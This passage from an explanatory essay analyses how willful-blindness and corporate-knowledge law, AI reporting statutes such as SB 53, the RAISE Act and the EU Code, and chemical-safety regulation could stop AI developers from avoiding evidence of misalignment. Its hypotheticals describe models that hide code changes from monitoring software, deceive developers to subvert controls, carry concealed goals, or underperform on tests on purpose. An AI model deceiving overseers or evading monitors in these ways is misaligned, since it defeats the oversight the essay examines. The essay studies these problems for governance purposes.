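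SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other companies to infringe its patent. The Supreme Court held, in an opinion that FindLaw reprints, that inducing infringement requires knowledge of the infringement, but that willful blindness is enough. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The appeals court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court rejected that test because a risk can be known without being highly probable, and because a person can be indifferent without making any effort to stay ignorant.

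Pentalpha still lost. It had researched the market, where sales of SEB's fryer were growing, and its decision to copy nearly the whole design suggested that it thought the technology was advanced and valuable. The Court concluded that a jury could find Pentalpha had believed the fryer was very probably patented. The evidence of avoidance was that Pentalpha had copied a fryer made for sale overseas, and its chief executive, a named inventor on many American patents, knew that such products usually carry no American patent markings. The most damaging evidence was his decision not to tell the lawyer about the copying. The Court could imagine no motive for this except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

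An AI developer would be in a similar position if it hired outside evaluators to clear a model and withheld the transcripts that had worried its own researchers.

It is less clear whether doing nothing can count as a deliberate action. In one case, strangers offered a man $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat and drove him for hours to a deserted beach, arriving at midnight. The Ninth Circuit (2016) held, in a decision that sets no precedent, that a jury could treat his failure to ask questions as deliberate ignorance. By that reasoning, a manager who leaves a suspicious signal unchecked might be willfully blind even if he does nothing to suppress it.

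Simons (2022) expected *Global-Tech* to encourage courts to use the willful blindness doctrine in other areas of civil and criminal law. An AI law that punishes only knowing violations might therefore cover willful blindness without mentioning it.

### Blind-eye knowledge

English law has a similar concept called blind-eye knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen. The House of Lords considered it in 2001 in *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others*, a case about the ship *Star Sea*. In 1990 the ship had caught fire, the crew could not put the fire out, and the ship was a total loss. According to Casemine, the insurers argued that they did not have to pay because the owners had sent the ship to sea with blind-eye knowledge that it was unseaworthy. The Lords held that such knowledge requires a positive decision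 not to look, and they ruled against the insurers because the insurers had not proved that the owners made one.

Lord Scott explained that the suspicion must also be firmly grounded and about specific facts, because otherwise owners could lose their insurance for mere negligence. An owner who has good reason to think the fire extinguishers are broken and decides not to have them checked has blind-eye knowledge, but a feeling that old ships tend to have faults is not enough. A developer's general worry that large models might conceal goals would probably be too vague as well.

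### What a company knows

American courts usually treat a company as knowing what any of its employees learned in the course of the job. In the hypothetical, the company would count as knowing about the suspicious activations because its four researchers know about them. Courts have disagreed about what to do when no single employee knows enough.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, dealt with a law requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer handed a teller several checks for less than $10,000 each and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew, so that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank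 knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted two head tellers of helping it break the law.

The bank objected that this instruction let a jury convict it just for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit replied that large companies divide knowledge into compartments, and that they should not escape liability because no single employee knew all the relevant facts. Pooled knowledge was not enough for a conviction, because the law also required willfulness. The jury had to find that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. It heard evidence of both, including that one head teller had decided not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer" and that employees had speculated that he was a bookmaker.

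The D.C. Circuit (2010) ruled that jurors can't pool employees' knowledge to decide what a company knew under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies for knowingly submitting false bills to the government. SAIC, a contractor, had promised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unbiased advice on recycling radioactive material, but it was also working with companies that had an interest in the outcome. The trial judge told the jury to pool the knowledge of all SAIC's employees, and the resulting award came to about $6.5 million after tripling and penalties. The appeals court threw out that award but upheld the finding that SAIC had broken its contract. It objected that jurors could find fraud by combining innocent knowledge held by people who had never spoken to each other, and the company would then pay triple damages for what might be only negligence.

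That objection is persuasive, but the ruling did not leave companies free to keep their employees uninformed. The False Claims Act defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, because Congress wanted to catch executives who avoid learning what their subordinates know. If a company's structure prevents it from learning that its claims are false, a court may take the structure as evidence of deliberate ignorance. A rule forbidding interpretability researchers to write to the people who approve releases could be such evidence. Kornhauser (2020) similarly argues in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance* that deliberate ignorance in a group depends on who holds the knowledge and who has the authority to decide.

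Pooling could still matter if three research teams each had a weak signal of misalignment and the signals together were strong evidence of it, but not if none of the teams had looked.

### Directors' duty to monitor

Company law can require directors to set up a way of learning about problems before they suspect any. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, shareholders of an American health-care company sued its directors after illegal payments to doctors had cost the company about $250 million. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved a small settlement, but said that directors act in bad faith if they make no attempt to ensure the company has a reasonable system for reporting problems to them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this rule in 2006 and confirmed that directors are also liable if they have a reporting system but consciously ignore it.

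In 2019 the same court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for learning about food-safety problems. A board that never arranged to hear about misalignment might be in a similar position, because safety is just as central to a company building very powerful AI.

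But the duty is easy to satisfy. Directors must make a good-faith effort to create a reporting system, and courts rarely hold them liable just because the system worked badly. A board that received a safety report every quarter would probably be protected even if the company had only one interpretability researcher. Shareholders usually bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, not to the people its product harmed.

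### Is willful ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Someone who avoids the truth lacks knowledge, so courts need a reason to treat him as if he had it. The usual reason is that he is as much to blame as someone who knew. This is most convincing for a courier who wants the money, thinks he is probably carrying drugs, and leaves a compartment in the car shut only so that he can truthfully deny knowing. He would have driven the car even if he had known. It is hard to see why he should be less guilty than a courier who looked inside.

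But other people avoid the truth because they would feel obliged to act on it, as many choosers apparently did in the experiment by Dana and colleagues. Someone who would have stopped if he had known seems less willing to do harm than someone who knows and carries on.

*Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) discusses criminal defence lawyers who cut off a talkative client so they can keep denying that they know he is guilty. Luban distinguishes foxes, who arrange their ignorance in advance so they can carry out a plan and deny it later, from ostriches, who look away out of moral weakness. If that distinction matters, a developer that designs its reporting lines to keep bad news from executives is more to blame than a manager who looks away because he cannot face another delay.

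Douglas Husak and Craig Callender also made a person's motive for staying ignorant part of their account. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, objects that motive does not separate drug couriers from lawyers and doctors, who she thinks are justified in not finding out whether a client or patient is telling the truth. She would blame people for contrived ignorance only if they were unjustified in remaining ignorant. Her test would suit the hypothetical well, because outsiders cannot see the manager's motives but could judge whether checking a possible concealed goal was worth three weeks of work.

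Another objection, which Husak and Callender developed, is that judges should not stretch a statute that punishes only knowing conduct to cover other conduct, even if it is equally blameworthy. Kennedy argued this in *Jewell* and again in *Global-Tech*, where he was the only Supreme Court justice to dissent. He added that equal blame is a poor reason to extend patent law, which exists to encourage invention, not to punish wrongdoers. The majority answered that encouraging invention does not require courts to protect people who take deliberate steps to stay ignorant.

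Sarch's *Beyond Willful Ignorance* examines a tension in the doctrine. If courts treat willful ignorance as knowledge because the two are equally blameworthy, they have no obvious reason to exclude other states of mind that are just as bad. Sarch has also argued that willful ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge when the person has seriously failed in a duty to inform himself. A driver has no general duty to search a borrowed car for hidden compartments, but a company that builds a potentially dangerous model has a much stronger duty to examine it.

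The objection about stretching statutes seems right for criminal law, and legislatures can answer it by writing statutes that explicitly cover deliberate ignorance, as Congress did in the False Claims Act. The dispute about blame matters less for rules meant to prevent harm. A defence of ignorance would reward people for not looking, which is reason enough for those rules to treat not looking as knowing.

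### People who never come to suspect

In his *Jewell* dissent, Kennedy imagined a mother who gives her child a gift-wrapped package on vacation in Mexico. The child chooses not to find out what is inside before taking it home, but is completely innocent because nothing suggests that the package contains drugs.

The manager in the hypothetical is closer to Jewell than to the child. In the earlier example, a suspicious signal raised the chance of misalignment from 5% to 50%. Neither the Model Penal Code nor *Global-Tech* defines "high probability" numerically. A 5% chance clearly isn't enough, but lawyers could argue about whether 50% is.

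Executives who had decided a year earlier against any interpretability project would have had no signal of misalignment. Even if they had wanted to avoid a costly finding, they would not have been willfully blind, because they would have had no strong suspicion to confirm. The doctrine also would not apply to executives who sincerely believed the model was safe, however little they had done to find out.

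Jewell could hardly help being suspicious after a stranger offered him easy money to drive a car with a hidden compartment. But a developer may have no reason to suspect a concealed goal until someone uses a probe or a feature dictionary on the model. The willful blindness doctrine therefore makes the first inexpensive test legally risky. A developer that runs the test, sees something suspicious and stops has created evidence of its own suspicion, while one that never runs it can truthfully say that it suspected nothing.

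Under the Model Penal Code, failing to act is an offence only if some law imposes a duty to act, so not looking for misalignment is not a crime by itself. A standard of constructive knowledge, which treats people as knowing what a reasonable search would have revealed, could cover executives who did not look, but a court would first have to decide what search a reasonable developer would have made.

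## What knowledge should set off an AI developer's duties?

A law that obliges an AI developer to act on evidence of misalignment has to specify how much the developer must know before the duty begins. Current laws and company policies word this threshold quite differently, and the wording can determine whether the manager in the hypothetical gains by not investigating a suspicious signal.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

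California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days "of discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

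Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. Under the fourth, which is much closer to misalignment, a developer must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.

This category excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The category covers only a model's behavior, so finding a concealed goal in the activations of a model that has not yet deceived anyone doesn't count as an incident. Excluding stress tests is reasonable, because a developer would probably run fewer of them if it had to report every one that elicited deception.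 But as a result, SB 53 seldom requires a developer to report what it finds by deliberately searching.

SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until it has confirmed a suspicion. The standard for employees is lower. A developer may not punish a safety employee for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that it exists. A researcher might therefore have enough evidence to be protected as a whistleblower before the company has enough to be required to report.

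New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers the same four kinds of incident but sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours start from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or from the developer's "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

The act already included the second starting point when it was first signed in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. But Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, which the law firm DWT quotes in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a clock that ran only from "the determination". If the amendments had adopted that wording, a company could have postponed its duty by not making a determination. The amendments Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 kept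 both starting points, so the clock can start once a developer's staff know the relevant facts, even if nobody has made a determination.

Seventy-two hours is very little time to evaluate interpretability evidence. The check in the hypothetical would take three weeks, so the company would have to decide whether its belief was reasonable long before it had the result. But the act allows a developer to amend its report later, which makes an early and uncertain report less risky. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to prepare procedures for distinguishing a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time. It also notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, which California's agency lacks. The department could use it to explain what a reasonable belief requires.

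Both states cap the penalty for not reporting at $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York, and impose it only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These penalties are far smaller than the net $1.5 billion that a finding cost the developer in the earlier example. But neither state's reporting duty requires a developer to delay or withdraw a model, so a finding should also cost much less under these laws than under the commitment in that example.

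### The European Code

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply, or they can use other methods.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when they "become aware" of their model's involvement, and the duty also applies if they only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. The Code has no equivalent of California's category for deception that has not yet hurt anyone.

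Evidence of a concealed goal could instead require a signatory to update its Model Report, where it explains to the EU's AI Office why its model's risks are acceptable. Signatories must update the report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code lists misalignment as a possible source of risk, and near misses and changes in a model's propensities can be grounds for an update.

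A material improvement in evaluation methods may also be grounds for an update. A signatory could therefore have to update its report because researchers elsewhere have published a better way to find concealed goals, even if its own staff have found nothing. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and it cannot avoid this duty by declining to look. But the deadline for an update prompted by a new method depends on when the developer becomes aware of the grounds, so the update could come later if the developer employs nobody who understands interpretability and is slow to notice the method.

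### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, uses the phrase "if we determine" in its threshold for automated AI research, which lets the company decide when it has crossed the threshold. The measures Anthropic plans for models past that threshold include alignment assessments that make meaningful use of interpretability.

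The policy treats misalignment differently. The relevant threshold applies to AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, if it is "plausible" that they could commit sabotage that made a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Systems can meet this threshold without anyone having found a bad goal in them. Anthropic then plans to publish its view of the systems' capabilities, propensities and overall risk. It also recommends that every developer in this position make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage, which Anthropic expects to do itself but doesn't guarantee. As with Karnofsky's capability tripwires, a developer that followed this recommendation would gain little from not looking for misalignment.

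OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on April 15, 2025, also ties its main duties to capabilities. According to the company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model needs safeguards when it reaches "High" capability in one of three areas. Deliberately doing badly on tests and undermining safeguards are only research categories, which carry no such duty. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the framework's sections on safeguards generally set no required level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

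In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model still in development, though it had not yet classified the model as Critical for cyber capability. It announced that it "cannot rule out" that level and paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. That month it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November it required a safety review before a model advanced from one stage of development or release to the next, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

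If duties applied whenever a developer could not rule out a danger, the developer could not avoid them by declining to look for it. This rule suits dangerous capabilities, because failing even easy tests can be evidence that a model lacks them. But no existing test can rule out a concealed goal, so the same rule for misalignment would cover every powerful model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability levels. For misalignment, the relevant capability is reasoning well enough to get around basic oversight.

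Such promises can become legally binding. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and penalise them for breaking it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Code, and Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate document. A developer that writes "if we determine" into the framework it publishes under these laws has in effect chosen what triggers its own legal duties.

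### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, release identical models that hide some of their code changes from the software that monitors them. Ash's researchers suspect this, trace it to a mechanism inside the model, and show that suppressing the mechanism stops the deception. At Birch, a deception probe gives an alarming reading on ordinary coding work, and a manager cancels the follow-up. Cedar has never funded interpretability research, and its model passed the usual behavioural tests.

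Now suppose a law requires a developer to act if it has the necessary knowledge of such deception.

| Standard | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Must act | No duty | No duty | Records of the experiments and messages about the result |
| Willful blindness | Must act | Must act if the manager thought deception highly probable and cancelled the check to avoid confirming it | No duty | The probe's past accuracy, the manager's reasons, and Birch's spending on similar checks |
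| Reasonable belief based on known facts, as in New York | Must act | Must act if the reading was strong enough | No duty | The reading and the probe's past accuracy |
| Constructive knowledge | Must act | Must act if a reasonable developer would have finished the check | Must act if a reasonable search would have found the deception | Other developers' practice, published standards, and a new search of the stored model |

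Birch's case depends heavily on how often its probe gives false alarms. In the earlier example, a signal raised the estimated chance of misalignment from 5% to 50%. A probe that flagged 95% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones would have this effect. To raise the estimate to 90% while still flagging 95% of misaligned models, it could flag only about one aligned model in 180. Birch may be the only company that could have measured its probe's false alarm rate. If it never tried the probe on models it had good reason to trust, its manager can truthfully say he didn't know what the reading meant.

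New York's standard would make the case against Birch easier to prove because the manager's motive doesn't matter. The developer would have learned the same facts whether the manager cancelled the check out of fear or to save money. But a court would still need to know how reliable the probe was.

To prove the case against Cedar, investigators could search a stored copy of the model using methods available when it was released. If they found the deception within a week, Cedar would struggle to argue that no reasonable search could have revealed it. This test is a little unfair, because the investigators would already know what to look for. It also depends on Cedar having kept the version it released, which might have to be required by law.

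### Four ways to word the trigger

A duty that begins when a developer "determines" that its model is deceptive gives Birch a reason to stop investigating. Birch could also avoid the duty by defining a determination as a committee vote and not holding one. A duty that begins when the developer "learns of" deception is harder to postpone, because courts usually treat what an employee learned at work as the company's knowledge. But Birch's employees learned of a probe reading, not deception, so this wording would probably not cover Birch either.

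A "has reason to believe" standard could cover Birch, but it is expensive if the probe is unreliable. Suppose a developer runs the probe described above and must make the full $2 billion safety response after any high reading. With the earlier figures, running the probe costs $166 million on average, including $95 million for false alarms. If the developer only has to run a conclusive check after a high reading, the average cost falls to about $71 million plus the price of the check.

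Only the "should have discovered" standard covers Cedar. Its weakness is that a developer cannot know in advance how much searching will be enough. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. If a careful company tries two methods and finds nothing, an expert could testify years later that it should have tried a third. To guard against that, the company might spend its money on whatever would look most thorough in court, even if other work was more likely to find a concealed goal.

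It therefore makes sense to attach lighter duties to suspicion and heavier ones to confirmed findings. A developer could be required to check a model, or tell a regulator about it, as soon as the developer had reason to suspect deception, but to withdraw the model only after confirming the deception. The European Code does something similar for serious incidents. A signatory can report a suspected cause, record which facts it doesn't yet have, and update the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

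Early reports must also be safe to make. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A plaintiff's lawyer might still use such a report as evidence against the developer.

### Who decides what a reasonable search is?

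Standards and competitors' practice could gradually clarify what a developer "should have discovered". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so voluntary promises have already influenced the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects that the European Code, as a minimum standard of practice, may show which norms will shape expectations elsewhere.

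The laws refer to common practice. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The European Code defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of the most powerful models as the best available at the time.

Cedar's position would then weaken as its competitors did more interpretability work. Anthropic already does such work, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. A lawyer could ask why Cedar, with similar resources, did nothing. Cedar might reply that even Anthropic has called some of its methods experimental, and that nobody has shown how much of this work a careful company needs to do.

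The danger is that a handful of companies would set their own standard. If none of them searched deeply, a shallow search would be normal, and a chief lawyer could advise, as Ramakrishnan describes, that matching the best competitors offers some protection. A company that published an unusually deep search might also lead courts to expect more of it next time. Courts can still reject a low standard. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though few owners supplied them at the time. But radios were cheap and plainly worked, and it would be harder to persuade a court that a particular probe was necessary.

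### A duty to follow up

Lawmakers could avoid much of the argument about Birch's state of mind by requiring developers to take specific steps after a warning. For example, a developer might have to keep the model and data behind a high probe reading and, within 30 days, either run an agreed check or have a named executive sign a written reason for closing the inquiry. If Birch neither ran the check nor gave a signed reason, a regulator could penalise it without proving what the manager believed or why he cancelled the work. If the manager wrote that the signal was inconclusive, the regulator could ask why he had not spent three weeks resolving it.

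Even an imperfect check can remove much of the uncertainty. If Birch ran a second test that was as accurate as the first but made independent errors, a high reading would raise the chance of misalignment from 50% to 95%, and a low one would reduce it to 5%. Two tests of the same activations might well make the same errors, though, so the second should use a different method if possible.

SB 53 already imposes parts of such a duty. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for safety employees who believe in good faith that the company's activities present a catastrophic danger. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If Birch's team lead used this channel, the directors would hear about the cancelled check within about three months and could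 no longer claim they didn't know. But SB 53 sets no deadline for an investigation and requires no particular test, so Birch could tell the team lead each month that it had decided to do nothing more.

Signatories of the European Code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and give this information to the AI Office on request. Closing an inquiry into a suspicious signal would arguably count as a key decision. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems go further, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. After a serious incident, providers must investigate without delay, and until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A similar rule for probe readings would stop a developer from retraining the model and removing the evidence before anyone had examined it.

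A follow-up duty could easily produce too many warnings. If researchers monitored 200 features and each gave a false alarm on 5% of aligned models, an aligned model would set off ten warnings on average. Executives would soon sign standard explanations without reading them. Lawmakers could limit the duty to a few signals chosen in advance, but if developers chose them, they could pick signals that rarely appeared or set the warning threshold far too high.

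The duty would also make the first test less attractive. In the earlier example, running the probe would cost Birch about $71 million on average under the duty, rather than just the price of the test if it could ignore the result. Birch could save that money by getting rid of its interpretability team, which would put it in the same position as Cedar. Lawmakers who require developers to follow up warnings therefore need to require the first test as well.

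## How do chemicals and drug laws make firms test and report?

For forty years American law let companies sell most industrial chemicals without testing them, but required them to report any serious danger they discovered. Drug makers must test a product before selling it. Comparing the two industries shows what each duty achieves when a company might prefer not to know about a product's dangers.

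### A duty to report without a duty to test

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it. Under section 8(e), a company must immediately tell EPA if it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that its chemical presents a substantial risk. The duty covers only information the company possesses or knows about. *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a 2009 EPA paper justifying the cost of the reports, explains that companies do not have to search for such information.

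However, the duty to report starts early. EPA told companies in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion itself. A company that finds a significant increase in tumours in an animal study should consider reporting it immediately, even if it believes that nobody is exposed to the chemical. EPA had found companies dismissing such results by weighing them against other evidence, much as the manager in the hypothetical called the suspicious signal inconclusive.

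Section 4 let EPA order tests if it found that the existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. If nobody had tested a chemical, EPA had little evidence of risk to justify ordering the first test. Even without evidence of risk, EPA could order tests of chemicals that companies made in large quantities and to which many people were exposed. But it had to write a regulation for each order and be ready to defend it in court. By 1991, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals since the law passed. EPA's inventory listed about 72,000 substances by 1994, of which 62,000 were already on the market when the agency began reviewing new ones.

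The few tests that companies did run were useful. GAO (1991) reported that EPA had evaluated 13 of the 22 chemicals and judged three of them harmful. One of the three, used mainly in making nylon, affected an estimated 839,000 workers. EPA had chosen these chemicals because it had some reason for concern, so the proportion of harmful chemicals is probably lower among untested chemicals as a whole.

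A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA before making it, but the notice did not have to include any tests. In the early years, about half the notices contained no toxicity data. EPA responded by learning to predict a chemical's toxicity from its molecular structure. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016) counts this as a success and reports that EPA regulated or required testing of more than 30% of some 50,000 new chemicals. Auer, Kover and colleagues are former EPA officials describing their own agency's work, and GAO (2006) cautioned that the predictions were not always accurate.

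In 1998 EPA examined the data on the chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year, which it counted at about 2,800. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, 43% of them had no toxicity information available, and only 7% had a full set of basic information. EPA then invited manufacturers to supply the missing data voluntarily. Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes, Low Marks* noted that this meant EPA did not have to make the findings required under section 4, but had little recourse against companies that refused, delivered late or submitted poor data.

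An AI regulator would face the same circular problem if it could order an interpretability search only after showing that a model might be misaligned. Cedar, the hypothetical developer that never funded interpretability research, would have produced no evidence for the regulator to cite.

### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress rewrote much of TSCA in June 2016. If EPA needs information to evaluate a chemical's risks, it can now require tests without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It can also order a company to test instead of issuing a regulation. In June 2022 EPA used this power to require tests of a PFAS (one of a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals) found in firefighting foam.

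The reform also requires EPA to reach a decision on each new chemical before a company can start producing it. Before 2016, the company could generally start if EPA raised no objection within the review period. If EPA now lacks the information to judge the risk, it must limit or prohibit the chemical, so missing information puts the company at a disadvantage, at least in principle.

Congress still did not require a basic set of tests for every chemical. It allowed EPA to order tests when deciding which existing chemicals to evaluate first, but barred the agency from using those orders to create a general minimum requirement. A company that makes an older chemical can wait until EPA asks about it.

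### Ten thousand late studies

The reporting duty also failed when companies did not report studies they had. After several enforcement cases, some companies complained that EPA's high penalties discouraged firms from going through their old files. EPA denied having changed its interpretation of the law, but in February 1991 it offered companies a one-time deal.

A company that joined the audit programme agreed to search its files and hand over every study it should have reported. It paid $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA waived any further penalty for reporting those studies late. EPA warned companies that did not join that it would actively pursue violations.

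The law then allowed penalties of up to $25,000 a day, so reporting an animal study ten years late could in theory have cost about $91 million. EPA would never have collected anything near that, but a company could not know in advance what it would pay. The programme replaced that uncertainty with set penalties. Its $1 million cap also rewarded thoroughness, because a company reached the cap at about 167 animal studies and could report any others without further penalty.

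According to EPA's 2009 paper, 123 companies joined the programme and sent in about 10,500 reports. That is about two-thirds of the 16,063 initial reports EPA had received under section 8(e) by June 2005, a period of more than 28 years.

Some of these reports may have concerned minor results. A company received protection only for the studies it handed over, so it had reason to include doubtful ones, especially after reaching the cap. The programme combined a reduced penalty with a threat, so nobody can tell how many studies either would have brought in alone. Even so, the number of reports is so large that many companies must have been holding results that EPA wanted.

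Companies had already run these studies, and the programme gave them no incentive to run new ones, so it reduced concealment but not strategic ignorance. An equivalent programme for AI developers would invite them to search their old research messages and experiment logs for suspicious signals. That could reveal Birch's cancelled follow-up, but Cedar would search its files and find nothing.

The number of reports had grown to 25,222 by mid-December 2025, according to the 2026 edition of EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. Excluding reports from the audit programme, companies sent in about 195 a year before mid-2005 and about 450 a year afterwards. This increase is evidence against the view that a reporting duty puts an end to testing. But nearly all the reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity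 tests, according to EPA. Some of the growth may also come from tests that companies ran to satisfy regulators abroad, since they must report a dangerous result to EPA wherever they obtained it.

### DuPont's silence about PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a PFAS chemical, to make Teflon. The lawyer Robert Bilott obtained internal DuPont documents while suing the company on behalf of a West Virginia farmer, and in 2001 he sent many of them to EPA. The agency concluded that DuPont had information about PFOA's risks as early as 1981 and had violated the law by not reporting it.

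In December 2005, DuPont settled by agreeing to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental statute. HealthDay's *EPA Fines DuPont $16.5M for Teflon Cover-Up* (2005) reported that seven of the eight violations were failures to report data. DuPont admitted no liability, and a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*.

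DuPont's record fine was small relative to its profits from Teflon. The Los Angeles Times article *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* put the maximum penalty at $313 million and a year's Teflon profits at about $200 million. DuPont therefore paid about 3% of the maximum, or 5% of one year's Teflon profits, more than two decades after it first had information that EPA said it should have reported.

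As with other disclosure duties, weak enforcement gives a company little reason to stop testing, while heavier fines for failing to report results would give it more reason to avoid testing. EPA could raise the fines without discouraging testing only if it could also require the tests.

In another PFAS case, which went better, reports under section 8(e) alerted EPA in the late 1990s to PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents that harmed laboratory animals and had spread to people and wildlife around the world. Auer and colleagues recount that the American manufacturer voluntarily stopped producing it after talks with EPA. Companies have also told EPA that they changed labels, ran further studies or halted production because of results they reported. A reporting duty can therefore make a product safer without forcing the company to withdraw it, but only if somebody has done the study.

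### Information a company ought to have

Section 8(a) of TSCA uses a broader standard. When EPA demands data under it, a company must supply everything "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" the company. EPA's regulations define this as all the information in the company's possession or control, plus what a reasonable person in a similar position might be expected to possess, control or know. This is a form of constructive knowledge, so a company cannot justify a blank answer by saying that the person filling in the form never asked the laboratory.

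EPA adopted this standard in a 2023 rule on PFAS. Any company that has made or imported these chemicals since 2011 must report how much it handled, how it used and disposed of them, who was exposed and what it knows about their dangers. An importer may have to ask its suppliers what their products contain. EPA has postponed the reporting period more than once, and in November 2025 it proposed to exempt importers of finished articles, among others. It is therefore not yet clear how much information reluctant companies will disclose under this standard.

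The rule requires a company to look for information that already exists within its reach, but not to run new tests. Under a similar rule for misalignment, Birch's directors would have to ask the interpretability team about alarming probe readings. Cedar might have to ask the outside evaluators who tested its model. Cedar would not have to examine the model's activations unless courts decided that a developer in its position should already know what such an examination would reveal.

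### Why ignorance pays in court

EPA seldom restricted chemicals under the old law. GAO (1994) concluded that the law's high standards usually discouraged the agency from restricting them. Fear of a ban therefore cannot fully explain why companies tested so little. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the legal scholar Wagner (1997) partly blamed the courts for this.

To win in court, someone who falls ill decades after exposure to a chemical must prove that the chemical was probably the cause. That takes scientific research, which the manufacturer is in the best position to do. If the manufacturer does none, the victim and the government are unlikely to do it either, and the victim loses. If the manufacturer does the research and finds a danger, it has supplied evidence for a lawsuit against itself, and even a thorough testing programme may not protect it in court.

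Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. To show directly that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others, which nobody will ever do. But a company can screen a chemical for serious hazards with one or two short laboratory tests, and a full cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million in the 1990s. Courts place the burden of both kinds of uncertainty on the victim, even though the company could have removed the second kind by testing.

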